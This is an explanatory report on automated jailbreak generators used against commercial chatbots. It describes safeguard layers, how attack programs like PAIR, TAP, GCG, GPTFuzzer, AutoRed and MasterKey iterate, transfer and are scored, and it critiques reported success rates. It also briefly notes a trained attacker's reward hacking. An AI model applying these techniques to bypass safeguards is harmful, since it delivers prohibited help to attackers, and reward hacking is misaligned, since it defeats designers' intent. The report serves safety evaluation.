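# Automated jailbreak generation against deployed chatbots

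## What protects a chatbot and what counts as a jailbreak

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to produce text. Providers prohibit some of the help a model could give, such as help with weapons or malicious software, and build safeguards to stop the chatbot from giving it. A jailbreak is an input that gets the chatbot to give the prohibited help anyway.

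Hobbyists write many jailbreaks. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites a count of 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. Programs called attack generators can also write them. An attack generator writes a candidate prompt, sends it to the target chatbot and usually uses the reply to improve the next candidate. Researchers and providers publish these programs' success rates, which readers take as evidence of how safe a chatbot is. The strength of that evidence depends on what the program attacked and what its operators counted as a success.

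### Where a request can fail

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and holds them for payment, and the chatbot refuses. At least five parts of the service could have stopped the request.

Part of a chatbot's protection is the language model itself, which providers train to decline dangerous requests. In its system card for GPT-5 (a system card is the safety document that accompanies a release), OpenAI says that models were traditionally trained either to help as fully as possible or to refuse outright. This worked against openly malicious prompts but was unreliable when users obscured their purpose. OpenAI therefore moved towards "safe completions", which can be partial answers that, for example, address a biology question at a general level but leave out the dangerous detail.

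The refusal could also come from the system prompt, instructions that the provider places before the user's message and that the user normally does not see. These may include specific rules about what to decline.

Filters work outside the main model. An input filter checks the request, and an output filter checks the reply. Many filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that label text as permitted or prohibited. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that do both jobs for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic set them to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. Users experience these blocks as the model refusing. When a classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

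Finally, the provider can act against the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* states that trained staff review the accounts and conversations that automated systems flag. According to The AI Brief's summary of the post, penalties may include disabling the account, banning the user's other accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones. Account history can also change the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained this model so that it can refuse more broadly when a user has a high-risk flag. A borderline request could therefore fail from a flagged account but succeed from another.

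An attack on a deployed chatbot has to get past every layer of protection that acts before the reply arrives, but some layers act only afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic both analyse past conversations for misuse, so an attacker may get ransomware from the chatbot and still lose the account the next day. A test that ends with the reply doesn't measure these later protections.

### The model and the service

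Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same day. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went with fewer safeguards to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Because their safeguards differ, a jailbreak success rate measured on Mythos 5 would be weak evidence of the rate on Fable 5.

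A difference is harder to see when the provider has not announced it and one model name covers two routes of access. Ordinary users reach the model through the chat product, while software developers and most researchers use an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send prompts directly and in bulk. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts by both routes, within seconds of each other, to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems. Across nine benchmarks, the API answers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The researchers then added publicly circulating copies of the system prompts to their API requests for the five systems where they had them, but the average size of the gap only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Like other outside testers of closed services, they could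 not confirm that both routes led to exactly the same version of each model, so part of the gap may come from the models themselves.

Differences in protective behaviour can be much larger than the differences in accuracy, social bias and flattery that those benchmarks measured. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 long conversations in which a simulated user voiced delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Although they used the API versions that OpenAI provides specifically for studying how ChatGPT behaves, ChatGPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times more often in the chat product than through the API. In *Not the Same Protector* (2026), four models never produced the protective behaviour "safety confirmation" across thirty responses through the raw API, but all four produced it in at least one consumer interface.

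Some evidence suggests that chat products moderate content more strictly than APIs do. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) found systematic differences between the two routes for sensitive statements, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites evidence that the chat versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 moderated such prompts more strongly than their APIs did. But Kirgis and colleagues found a smaller gap in the opposite direction for ChatGPT-5, which behaved somewhat worse in the chat product. None of these studies measured jailbreaks, but together they make it unsafe to treat an API result as an upper limit on the danger in the chat product, or to assume that a jailbreak rate carries over from one route to the other, even with a fixed correction.

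Providers often report figures for the model alone. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in the Astra card without the safeguards it uses in production, and it states that they measure only "one layer" of the whole system. An outsider who attacks ChatGPT through its website tests the model and those safeguards together, so the two results can differ widely and both be correct. A provider can also change the model, the filters or the system prompt without telling anyone, as Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates*.

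### Defining a jailbreak

*SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak attacks and defences, gives a formal definition. Let P be a harmful request that the model M would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation T and sends the altered prompt T(P). The attack succeeds if

Judge(M(T(P)), P) = true,

that is, if a judge decides that the reply fulfils the intent of the original request. The judge compares the reply with P and never looks at T(P), because the disguise may have changed the wording so much that the intent no longer shows. For a deployed chatbot, M has to stand for the whole service.

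A prompt counts as a jailbreak only if the chatbot would normally refuse the underlying request. If the chatbot writes ransomware when simply asked, its safeguards have a gap, but no jailbreak has occurred. A tester therefore has to send the plain request first, to avoid crediting the attack generator with goals that needed no attack.

Providers define jailbreaks differently. Anthropic counts any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) defines jailbreaks as prompts designed to get around "safety guardrails". The Astra card, published six months later, replaces that phrase with "model refusal training". The later wording is narrower and suits a test that excludes the filters.

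Prompt injection is a related attack with a different victim. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with two stories. In the jailbreak, Alice manipulates her own prompt until a model tells her how to build a bomb. In the prompt injection, Bob uses a shopping assistant in his browser, and a seller, Charlie, hides text in a product page so that the assistant will recommend Charlie's product. Bob has asked for nothing improper, and the attack comes from material the assistant read for him.

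In practice, people use these terms more loosely. OpenAI calls Charlie's method "indirect" prompt injection and also recognises a "direct" form, in which the user tries to override instructions from the provider or developer. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking when the overridden instruction is a safety rule. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) adds together the separate jailbreak and injection scores from one of its filters. That is reasonable for a filter that should block both, but a success rate that mixed the two would be hard to interpret.

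Someone who can train a model further on examples they choose may weaken or remove its refusals. Shayegani and colleagues list such training-time attacks separately from those that work through the prompt. Unlike retraining, a jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, and another user can try the same input on the same service.

Most jailbreaks are narrow. Providers most fear a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many prohibited requests. In 2025 Anthropic described the worst kind as extracting detailed and accurate information for the majority of questions within a domain. In its 2026 post, the company used a different threshold, unblocking "an entire class of harmful behaviors", and reported that nobody had yet found such a jailbreak for Fable 5. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that Anthropic and its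 partners were still working on a standard definition, so anyone claiming that a chatbot has no universal jailbreak needs to state the threshold they used.

### Three hard cases

In the ransomware example, a disguised prompt might instead get the chatbot to produce code that does not run. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, would class this response as incorrect. They sort responses into rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful, and argue that coarser schemes substantially overestimate attack success. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) is similarly strict, counting a response as successful only if its content meaningfully advances the harm. The attack also fails under the definition in *SoK*, because the reply does not fulfil the request.

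A model that writes broken ransomware has still failed to refuse a request it should have declined. An engineer who wants to repair the refusal training needs a record of that failure, while someone estimating danger to the public can reasonably discard it. OpenAI has scored its tests both ways. The GPT-5.4 card, from March, penalises responses that break the company's safety policies, while the multi-turn test in the Astra card, from September, is scored on whether a response could meaningfully facilitate the harm. The broken ransomware would probably count against the model under the first rule and might well not under the second.

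If a chatbot gives accurate help that its safeguards should have refused, that is a jailbreak, but a trivial one if anyone could find the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks starts with capability gain, meaning how far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is classed as informational. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before any other tool could would have been serious, but one that finds it today gives the attacker nothing new.

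In June 2026, a dispute arose over how serious a safeguard bypass was. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. Anthropic did not deny the bypass, but it then reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. A success rate ignores severity, so it would give the Amazon finding the same weight as a bypass that produced a new weapon.

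*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* ties jailbreaking to responses that violate usage policies, which would exclude any response that breaks no written policy. A better test is whether the provider built a safeguard to stop the response. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt is not a jailbreak by this test, though some people call it one, because Anthropic does not try to prevent it and publishes the prompts itself. A harmless debugging question, however, may fall inside the safety margin, and a user who rewords it until it passes has defeated a working safeguard, even though the answer is not dangerous. Anthropic classes an intrusion into the margin as a minor jailbreak. Testers who draw their goals from whatever the filters block will therefore count some harmless answers as successes.

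### Red teaming, access and the success rate

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to expose its failures before someone exploits them. Testers use it both to find failures and to measure how common they are, and the two purposes call for different prompts. One success is enough to show that a failure exists, so the best prompts for finding failures are the ones most likely to cause them. Measuring how common failures are requires a representative sample of prompts.

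The GPT-5.4 card reports tests on both difficult and representative prompts. OpenAI built the difficult set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. For the representative set, it sampled real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. From this it estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy even without the other safeguards, or fewer than five violations in 10,000. That estimate applies to ordinary use. Nobody has a comparable sample of all the attacks that people might attempt, so a generator's success rate applies only to the attacks it produces.

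A generator's capabilities depend on its access to the target. With white-box access, the attacker has the full model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate how a change in the prompt would shift the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read replies. Shayegani and colleagues also describe partial access, for example to a model's architecture without its parameters. Outsiders normally have only black-box access to a commercial chatbot, but they can develop an attack on a substitute model and hope it transfers to the real target.

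The basic attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of tries, so a report has to state what counts as a try. Suppose a generator makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals and succeeds exactly once on 40 of the goals. It has succeeded on 40% of goals but only 4% of attempts. Allowing more attempts per goal can raise the rate per goal even when the chatbot has not changed.

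Measured success rates also depend on how responses are judged. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, blame inconsistent criteria for unreliable estimates of success. One common method, which *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) describes as standard, searches each response for set refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if none appears. This method can count ransomware that does not run, or a polite answer to a different question, as a success.

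## How automated attack generators work

Attack generators differ mainly in what information from a failed attempt they use to improve the next one. A closed commercial service gives some generators far less usable information than others.

### The basic loop

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) is an early, simple generator. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) describes a version with two language models, an attacker that writes the prompts and the target.

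The attacker writes a prompt intended to make the target fulfil a prohibited request, and the program sends it to the target. The judge reads the prompt and the target's reply, then returns 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for anything else. After a 0, the program passes the prompt, reply and score back to the attacker, which writes a new prompt. If the first reply is a flat refusal and the second is a friendly answer that leaves out everything requested, both score 0, but the attacker can use the difference between them when it writes the third prompt. The loop ends when the judge returns 1 or the program has used up its query budget, the number of attempts it may make against the target.

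The judge's output determines when the loop stops and, in most generators, also shapes the next candidate. A bad judge can therefore misdirect the search and miscount the results. Some early judges only searched for refusal phrases, which can miss real successes and count false ones. The list in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) included the word "illegal", so a reply that gave all the requested help and then warned that it was illegal would count as a refusal.

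Later judges are often language models. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 check whether each reply added anything to the question, whether it answered as the attacker wanted and whether it contained any of the requested content. A reply counted as a successful jailbreak only if all three answers were yes. GPT-4's labels matched those of human annotators on 94.84% of 640 replies.

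### Five sources of feedback

White-box access gives the most detailed feedback. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, presented GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). It leaves the prohibited request as it is and appends a string of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. It then alters the string to make the model more likely to open its reply by agreeing. If x is the full input and y is the chosen opening, the program tries to minimise the loss

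L(x) = −log p(y | x),

which falls as the opening becomes more probable. Testing every token in every position would take too long. GCG therefore calculates the gradient, which estimates how each substitution would change the loss. It draws a sample from the most promising substitutions, measures their loss exactly and keeps the best. This lets it detect that one refused prompt came closer to success than another, which a score of 0 or 1 cannot show. To find a single string that works for many requests, Zou and colleagues combined the losses for 25 requests and for more than one open model.

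In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new gradient-based attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining parts of them.

GPTFuzzer, another early generator, needs only black-box access. It is based on fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many altered inputs to make it fail. It randomly alters jailbreaks written by people and uses a judge model to find out which versions work. The results depend heavily on the original jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues tested GPTFuzzer on 160 prohibited questions. On GPT-4 it succeeded on 41% of them, but asking the questions directly worked for 38%. The list included topics such as political activities, where the models usually answered without any attack. On Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, GPTFuzzer did worse than direct questions, succeeding on 25% compared with 39%, possibly because Meta had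 trained the model to recognise well-known jailbreaks. The three popular human-written prompts in the comparison all had a 0% success rate on Llama 3.1.

PAIR belongs to a third family, in which an attacker model revises its prompts after reading the target's replies. Any language model that the public can query can be the attacker, including newer reasoning models. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) notes that this approach also avoids the need for the powerful hardware that gradient methods require. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) adds a check before each query, discarding candidate prompts that look unlikely to work, so the target receives fewer prompts. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) reported success on more than 80% of its test prompts against GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Chu and colleagues found that the extra check did not consistently raise the success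 rate. On GPT-4, PAIR succeeded on 80% of questions and TAP on 71%. Across all eight models, TAP succeeded on 64% and PAIR on 61%, while the questions asked plainly succeeded 41% of the time.

PAIR's attacker model does not change as it writes attacks. Other systems train the attacker with a reward that makes successful kinds of prompt more likely. MasterKey, an older system, trained its attacker on jailbreaks that had already worked. Training takes time, but the trained model can quickly write attacks for many goals.

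Finally, an attacker can repeat the same prompt without learning from earlier replies. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that is refused once may be answered the next time. In the comparison by Chu and colleagues, the closest method to this left each question unchanged and collected 50 replies under different sampling settings, which control the randomness. It succeeded on 68% of questions across five open models, compared with 57% for GCG. But the resampling method needed only one success in 50 replies, whereas the researchers judged a single reply to each prompt from the other generators. Some of its lead therefore comes from having more attempts.

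### What a closed service withholds

Outsiders cannot calculate a closed model's gradients, and the operator may withhold scores, such as the probability of each next token or a filter's confidence that a prompt is harmful. Refusals often come without a reason, and the user may not know which safeguard produced them. Fees, rate limits and account bans limit the number of attempts. These restrictions affect the five families differently.

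| Family | Feedback it uses | Effect of a closed service |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (GCG) | Gradients and exact loss | Loses all direct feedback, so the attacker must search on an open model |
| Mutation of known prompts (GPTFuzzer) | The judge's verdict on each version | Keeps the verdicts, because the attacker runs the judge, but can try fewer versions |
| Attacker model (PAIR, TAP) | The text of replies and the judge's score | Learns little when every blocked prompt gets the same notice |
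| Attacker trained by reward | Large numbers of scored attempts | Usually has to train on another model |
| Plain resampling | Only whether an attempt succeeded | Loses control of sampling settings in most chat products and can make fewer attempts |

A service that uses more than one model can also mislead an attack generator. If Claude Fable 5 handed a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, a generator that ignored the notice of the switch would revise its prompt using a response from the wrong model.

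Gradient methods can only reach a closed service by transfer. In 2023, Zou and colleagues developed their strings on two sizes of Vicuna, an open model, and tested them on 388 requests not used in the search. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the plain requests and 34.5% with the better of two strings added. Compliance rose to 46.9% when the researchers tried up to four strings per request and counted any success. The same procedure never got above 2.1% on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggested that the strings may have transferred better to OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT outputs.

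Better results on the open model do not guarantee better transfer. In one run, success on the closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, a sign that the string had become too specialised. Adding two more open models, both versions of Guanaco, raised success on the first Claude model from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%.

Black-box attacks can be just as specific to a target. Chu and colleagues tested LAA, a random-search attack, both directly on each model and with prompts developed on Vicuna. On GPT-3.5, the transferred prompts succeeded on 99% of questions and the direct attack on 100%. On Llama 2, the transferred prompts succeeded on only 21%, compared with 88% for the direct attack, so testing with transferred prompts alone would have made Llama 2 seem much safer than it was.

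### Counting queries

Developers often advertise generators by how few queries they need. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which restates the PAIR results, PAIR finds jailbreaks within twenty queries, a more than 250-fold improvement over GCG. That comparison depends on which queries are counted. In the 2023 experiments, GCG ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates at each, or 256,000 evaluations. But an attacker can run all of these on a private copy of an open model, then send the finished prompt to a closed chatbot in one query. GCG therefore needs far more computing than PAIR but can need fewer queries to the target chatbot, which are the only ones its provider can see.

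Chu and colleagues had trouble comparing methods because some counted rounds of optimisation as steps and others counted queries to the target. They allowed most methods 50 changes to the prompt for each question and gave GCG 500 of its own steps, which they considered comparable. However, GCG took an average of 2,162 minutes to work through the 160 questions, about three times as long as PAIR.

TAP and similar systems make extra calls to the models that write and assess candidate prompts. Those calls take time and money, but they don't use up attempts against the target. A query budget is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also states what the generator did beforehand.

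### Two recent systems

*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that does not start from existing prompts. The researchers gave an attacker model, Mistral Large, descriptions of fictional people and had it write harmful requests from each person's point of view. They sent a first batch to six small open models and gave each prompt one point for every model that produced an unsafe reply, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard 2. They then used these scores to train a verifier, a model that predicts a prompt's score from 0 to 6 without querying a target. The verifier filtered a much larger batch, and the attacker model rewrote prompts with low scores.

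Rewriting had a low yield. In an experiment with 50,000 prompts that the verifier had scored 0, the first round with Mistral Large produced 135 prompts with a score of 6 and 483 with a score of 5. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that producing the strongest prompts remains inefficient.

The researchers assembled a hard set of 820 prompts with a predicted score of 6 and a medium set of 6,342 prompts with a predicted score of 5. They then tested both fixed sets on eight larger models that had not been used to generate the prompts. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 81.83% of the hard prompts and 77.67% of the medium ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 43.54% and 29.19%. These are transfer results, since the generator received no replies from either model, and attacks regenerated using such replies might do better.

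It is less clear how many of these successes were jailbreaks. AutoRed prompts do not disguise a separate, plain request, so a tester cannot check whether the model would normally refuse that request or whether the reply fulfils it. Diao and colleagues also asked the models to assess the prompts without answering them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 41.64% of the hard prompts as potentially harmful, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 classified only 15.98% that way. The researchers concluded that the prompts hide their intent well, but some may instead have been legitimate technical questions whose answers Llama Guard 2 judged too strictly.

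In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA used rewards to train a small open model, Qwen3-8B, as an attacker. They wanted it to handle goals it had not seen in training, including ones that ordinary safety classifiers rarely cover. For each goal, a larger model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request and criteria for success. The attacker used the examples and suggested disguises to write a prompt, the target replied, and a judge model applied the criteria. In the best-performing scheme, a successful attack earned a reward of 1, an unsuccessful one 0 and badly formatted output −0.2.

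On the goals used in training, the average attack success rate was 85%, compared with 33.89% for the untrained model. On new goals it was 29.35%, compared with 20.87%. A version trained with Qwen3-8B as its target reached 37.8% on the new goals.

The researchers judged the familiar goals with rubrics and the new ones with detectors from garak, an open-source testing tool, so the gap between 85% and 29.35% isn't a clean measure of how well the attacker's skill carried over. The detectors look for set patterns and can miss a success that takes an unexpected form. On some new goals, both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero because the preparation step had changed the goal so much that the detector was checking for something else.

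The researchers did not train on the detectors because of earlier experiments in which they rewarded an attacker directly with a garak detector for one goal. This typically produced simpler attacks and more reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the designers intended.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the finished attackers on only two models, both open. Training directly against a commercial chatbot would be difficult because the provider would probably notice so many queries from one customer. The best results on familiar goals came after three passes through 36,220 training prompts, so even one attack per prompt would require more than 100,000 responses from the target.

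### Many variants of one weakness

Generators tend to repeat themselves. A mutation method makes small changes to prompts that have already worked, so its next successes usually resemble the last ones. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning gets the same reward for repeating a reliable trick as for finding a new one. PAIR stops at the first success on each goal without searching for another method. This repetition doesn't lower the attack success rate, because a hundred successes count the same whether they exploit one weakness or many, but it matters to a provider trying to fix the problem. Chu and colleagues found that even lightweight defences stopped the attacks derived from known prompts, because those attacks had similar patterns.

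Researchers use diversity scores to detect such repetition. A common method converts each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair. Prompts with similar meanings have a similarity close to 1. For n prompts with vectors e₁ to eₙ, a simple diversity score is

D = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j.

Diao and colleagues used a score of this general kind to compare the generated prompts with the seeds, the requests from which generators usually start, and with one another. GPTFuzzer's prompts scored 0.91 for distance from the seeds but only 0.65 for distance from one another, as would be expected if a generator wraps many different requests in similar text. AutoRed's hard set scored 0.93 and 0.83, while GCG scored 0.78 and 0.47.

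These scores measure differences in meaning, which can be a poor guide to differences in method. GCG keeps the original request in every prompt, so a more varied list of requests would raise its score even if the added string stayed the same. Two prompts on unrelated subjects may also exploit the same weakness.

Padmakumar and colleagues found that successful prompts from their best trained attackers were slightly less diverse, on average, than those from the untrained model. But among the trained attackers, the more successful ones tended to produce more diverse prompts. Rewarding diversity sometimes improved both diversity and success on new goals, but it made training unstable, and some runs collapsed.

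Coverage asks how many kinds of failure a generator has found. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define it as the share of categories with at least one finding above a set threshold:

C = categories with a finding / all categories.

The experiment used six categories, most of which, such as deception and tool misuse, go beyond jailbreaks. The generator had to cover at least five of the six (a coverage threshold of 0.8) and reach a diversity score of 0.7, using no more than 1,000 prompts. The researchers ran it on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and then removed one requirement at a time.

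| Version | Findings | Categories covered | Novel findings | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requirements | 47 | 6 of 6 | 12 | 0.81 |
| No diversity requirement | 39 | 4 of 6 | 6 | 0.42 |
| No coverage requirement | 44 | 2 of 6 | 10 | 0.78 |
| No limit on prompts | 52 | 6 of 6 | 13 | 0.83 |

Without the coverage requirement, the generator produced only three fewer findings, but all its findings fell into two categories. The diversity score barely changed, so a tester who looked only at that score and the total number of findings would have missed the problem. Coverage has weaknesses too. A single finding is enough to mark a category as covered, and a failure outside the six categories that the testers chose would not be counted.

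Novelty is how much a finding differs from what testers already knew. Wei and colleagues compared findings with their own starting prompts, patterns in public benchmarks and known families of attack. They also had experts rate each finding's novelty from 1 to 10. Twelve of the 47 findings in the full version counted as novel. Such a count depends on how complete the comparison list is, and it should shrink as researchers publish more attacks.

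Doubling the limit to 2,000 prompts did little to increase the variety. The number of findings rose from 47 to 49, and the number of novel ones stayed at 12.

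## The MasterKey study of commercial chatbots

In 2023, when most jailbreak research still focused on ChatGPT, a team led from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore tested an attack generator on several commercial chatbots. In *MASTERKEY*, Deng, Liu and colleagues first measured how well existing jailbreaks worked on each chatbot, then trained a language model to write new ones. An early version of the paper appeared in 2023 as *JAILBREAKER*, and the team presented the final version at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in early 2024.

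The main targets were two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard (now Gemini) and Microsoft's Bing Chat (now Copilot). In the paper, "GPT-3.5" and "GPT-4" mean the versions of ChatGPT that ran on those models, not the models alone. The researchers also ran some tests on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu.

### Written and enforced policies

Before attempting any jailbreaks, the researchers compared what each provider prohibited with what its chatbot refused. They sorted the providers' written rules into ten categories, wrote five questions for each category and asked the chatbots directly.

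| Service | Categories prohibited in writing | Categories enforced | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | 5 | Did not enforce its rules on political campaigning and high-risk government decisions |
| Bard | 6 | 5 | Did not enforce its rule on misleading content |
| Bing Chat | 6 | 4 | Did not enforce its rules on misleading and inappropriate content |
| Ernie | 8 | 9 | Restricted political campaigning without a written rule |

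Five questions are weak evidence that a provider does not enforce a rule, and MasterKey does not specify how many of the five a chatbot had to refuse for the rule to count as enforced. The questions also varied in how clearly they broke the rules. The published example for political campaigning is about how to win over swing voters in a close election, which a provider could reasonably treat as ordinary political discussion.

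The comparison was more useful for choosing the goals of the attacks, which the researchers limited to the four categories that all four providers both prohibited and enforced: illegal activity, harmful or abusive content, violations of privacy, and adult content. This reduced but did not remove the risk of counting an answer as a jailbreak when the chatbot would have given it anyway. The paper records enforcement as a tick or a cross and does not report how often the chatbots answered the plain questions. A chatbot that usually refused a question might still have answered it in one of ten attempts.

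### Existing jailbreaks on four chatbots

For the first experiment, Deng and colleagues collected 85 existing jailbreak prompts from a public website and earlier research. Some had been written with ChatGPT in mind, so the researchers replaced its name with that of each target. They combined every prompt with five questions from each of the four categories and sent each combination ten times:

85 prompts × 20 questions × 10 rounds × 4 chatbots = 68,000 queries.

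MasterKey reports that the attacks succeeded on 21.12% of queries to GPT-3.5, 7.13% to GPT-4, 0.63% to Bing Chat and 0.40% to Bard. The researchers reviewed the replies by hand.

The same prompts worked about eleven times as often on GPT-4 as on Bing Chat, even though the two services may have shared a model. The Verge reported in March 2023, in an article that Deng and colleagues cite, that Bing Chat was running GPT-4. Microsoft's filters and instructions could explain the difference, but so could further training of the model or the fact that some of the prompts suited ChatGPT better.

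The services also responded differently to failed attacks. Both versions of ChatGPT named the policy the request had broken and explained it further when asked. Bard and Bing Chat said only that they could not help. Without access to the services' internals, the researchers inferred that Bard and Bing Chat checked their output as they generated it.

Deng and colleagues counted a reply as a success if the chatbot tried to answer the prohibited question. They did not check whether the answer was correct, so ransomware that did not run would have counted. MasterKey's success rates therefore probably overstate how often an attacker would have got usable help. The paper does not report how many people reviewed the replies or how often they agreed.

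### A mismatch in the denominators

The published percentages do not fit the stated design. Each chatbot should have received 4,250 queries in each category (85 prompts × 5 questions × 10 rounds). For adult content on GPT-3.5, the paper reports 400 successes and a rate of 23.53%, which implies only 1,700 queries. The figures for the other 15 combinations of chatbot and category also imply 1,700 queries each.

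Dividing the reported successes by the stated number of queries gives much lower rates:

| Chatbot | Reported successes | Published rate | Rate under the stated design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,436 | 21.12% | 8.45% |
| GPT-4 | 485 | 7.13% | 2.85% |
| Bard | 27 | 0.40% | 0.16% |
| Bing Chat | 43 | 0.63% | 0.25% |
| All four | 1,991 | 7.32% | 2.93% |

The paper does not explain the mismatch, and it is impossible to tell from its figures which number is wrong. If the researchers ran all 68,000 queries and counted every success, the published rates are two and a half times what they should be. If the rates are right, either the researchers ran only 27,200 queries or the success counts are too low. GPT-3.5, for example, would have had to answer 1,000 of the 4,250 adult-content queries, not 400, to match its published rate.

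The ranking of the chatbots does not change, because the same factor applies to every entry. But anyone who quotes 21.12% as GPT-3.5's failure rate in 2023 is using a figure that could actually be 8.45%.

### Training the generator

MasterKey is a version of the open model Vicuna-13B that the researchers trained to rewrite jailbreak prompts. The training had three stages.

In the first stage, "dataset building and augmentation", the researchers created the examples by removing product names from the 85 existing prompts, having ChatGPT write variants, and adding a prompt of their own that already worked on all four main targets. In the second, "continuous pre-training and task tuning", they trained Vicuna on the typical patterns of jailbreaks and on rewording a prompt while keeping its meaning.

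The third stage, "reward ranked fine tuning", taught the model to prefer rewrites that worked widely. The researchers tried prompts on the chatbots and gave each prompt one point per success:

R = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ,

where sᵢ is 1 if the prompt succeeded on target i and 0 if it failed. A prompt that worked on several services therefore earned more than one that worked only on ChatGPT. The model then learned from examples of both good and bad rewrites.

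MasterKey got its feedback during training. In the main test, it wrote ten variants of each starting prompt, and the researchers sent them all to the chatbots. They also tested two reduced versions of the system. The one without the reward stage had a lower success rate than the full system, and the one labelled as having no fine-tuning had the lowest.

### Results

For comparison, the researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the original Vicuna rewrite the same 85 prompts. Each of the four rewriting models produced 850 prompts, which the researchers combined with the 20 questions and sent to the four chatbots, for a total of 272,000 queries. They report repeating each experiment five times, but the total covers only one pass.

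The paper breaks the results down by category. Averaging the four categories gives these success rates per query:

| Source of the prompts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Bing Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 85 existing prompts | 21.1% | 7.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 23.6% | 8.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 32.7% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Rewritten by Vicuna | 2.7% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
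| Rewritten by MasterKey | 43.7% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 13.6% | 21.6% |

The paper's main comparison is between average jailbreak success rates of 7.33% for existing prompts and 21.58% for MasterKey, both across the same four chatbots. The introduction mentions five chatbots just before giving the 21.58% figure, but that average excludes Ernie.

The averages don't show that MasterKey's largest relative gains were on Bard and Bing Chat. It roughly doubled the success rate of the existing prompts on the two versions of ChatGPT, but raised it from 0.43% to 14.51% on Bard and from 0.63% to 13.63% on Bing Chat. The low rates in the first experiment therefore mainly showed that existing prompts worked badly on these two services, and were poor evidence that the services could resist prompts written for them.

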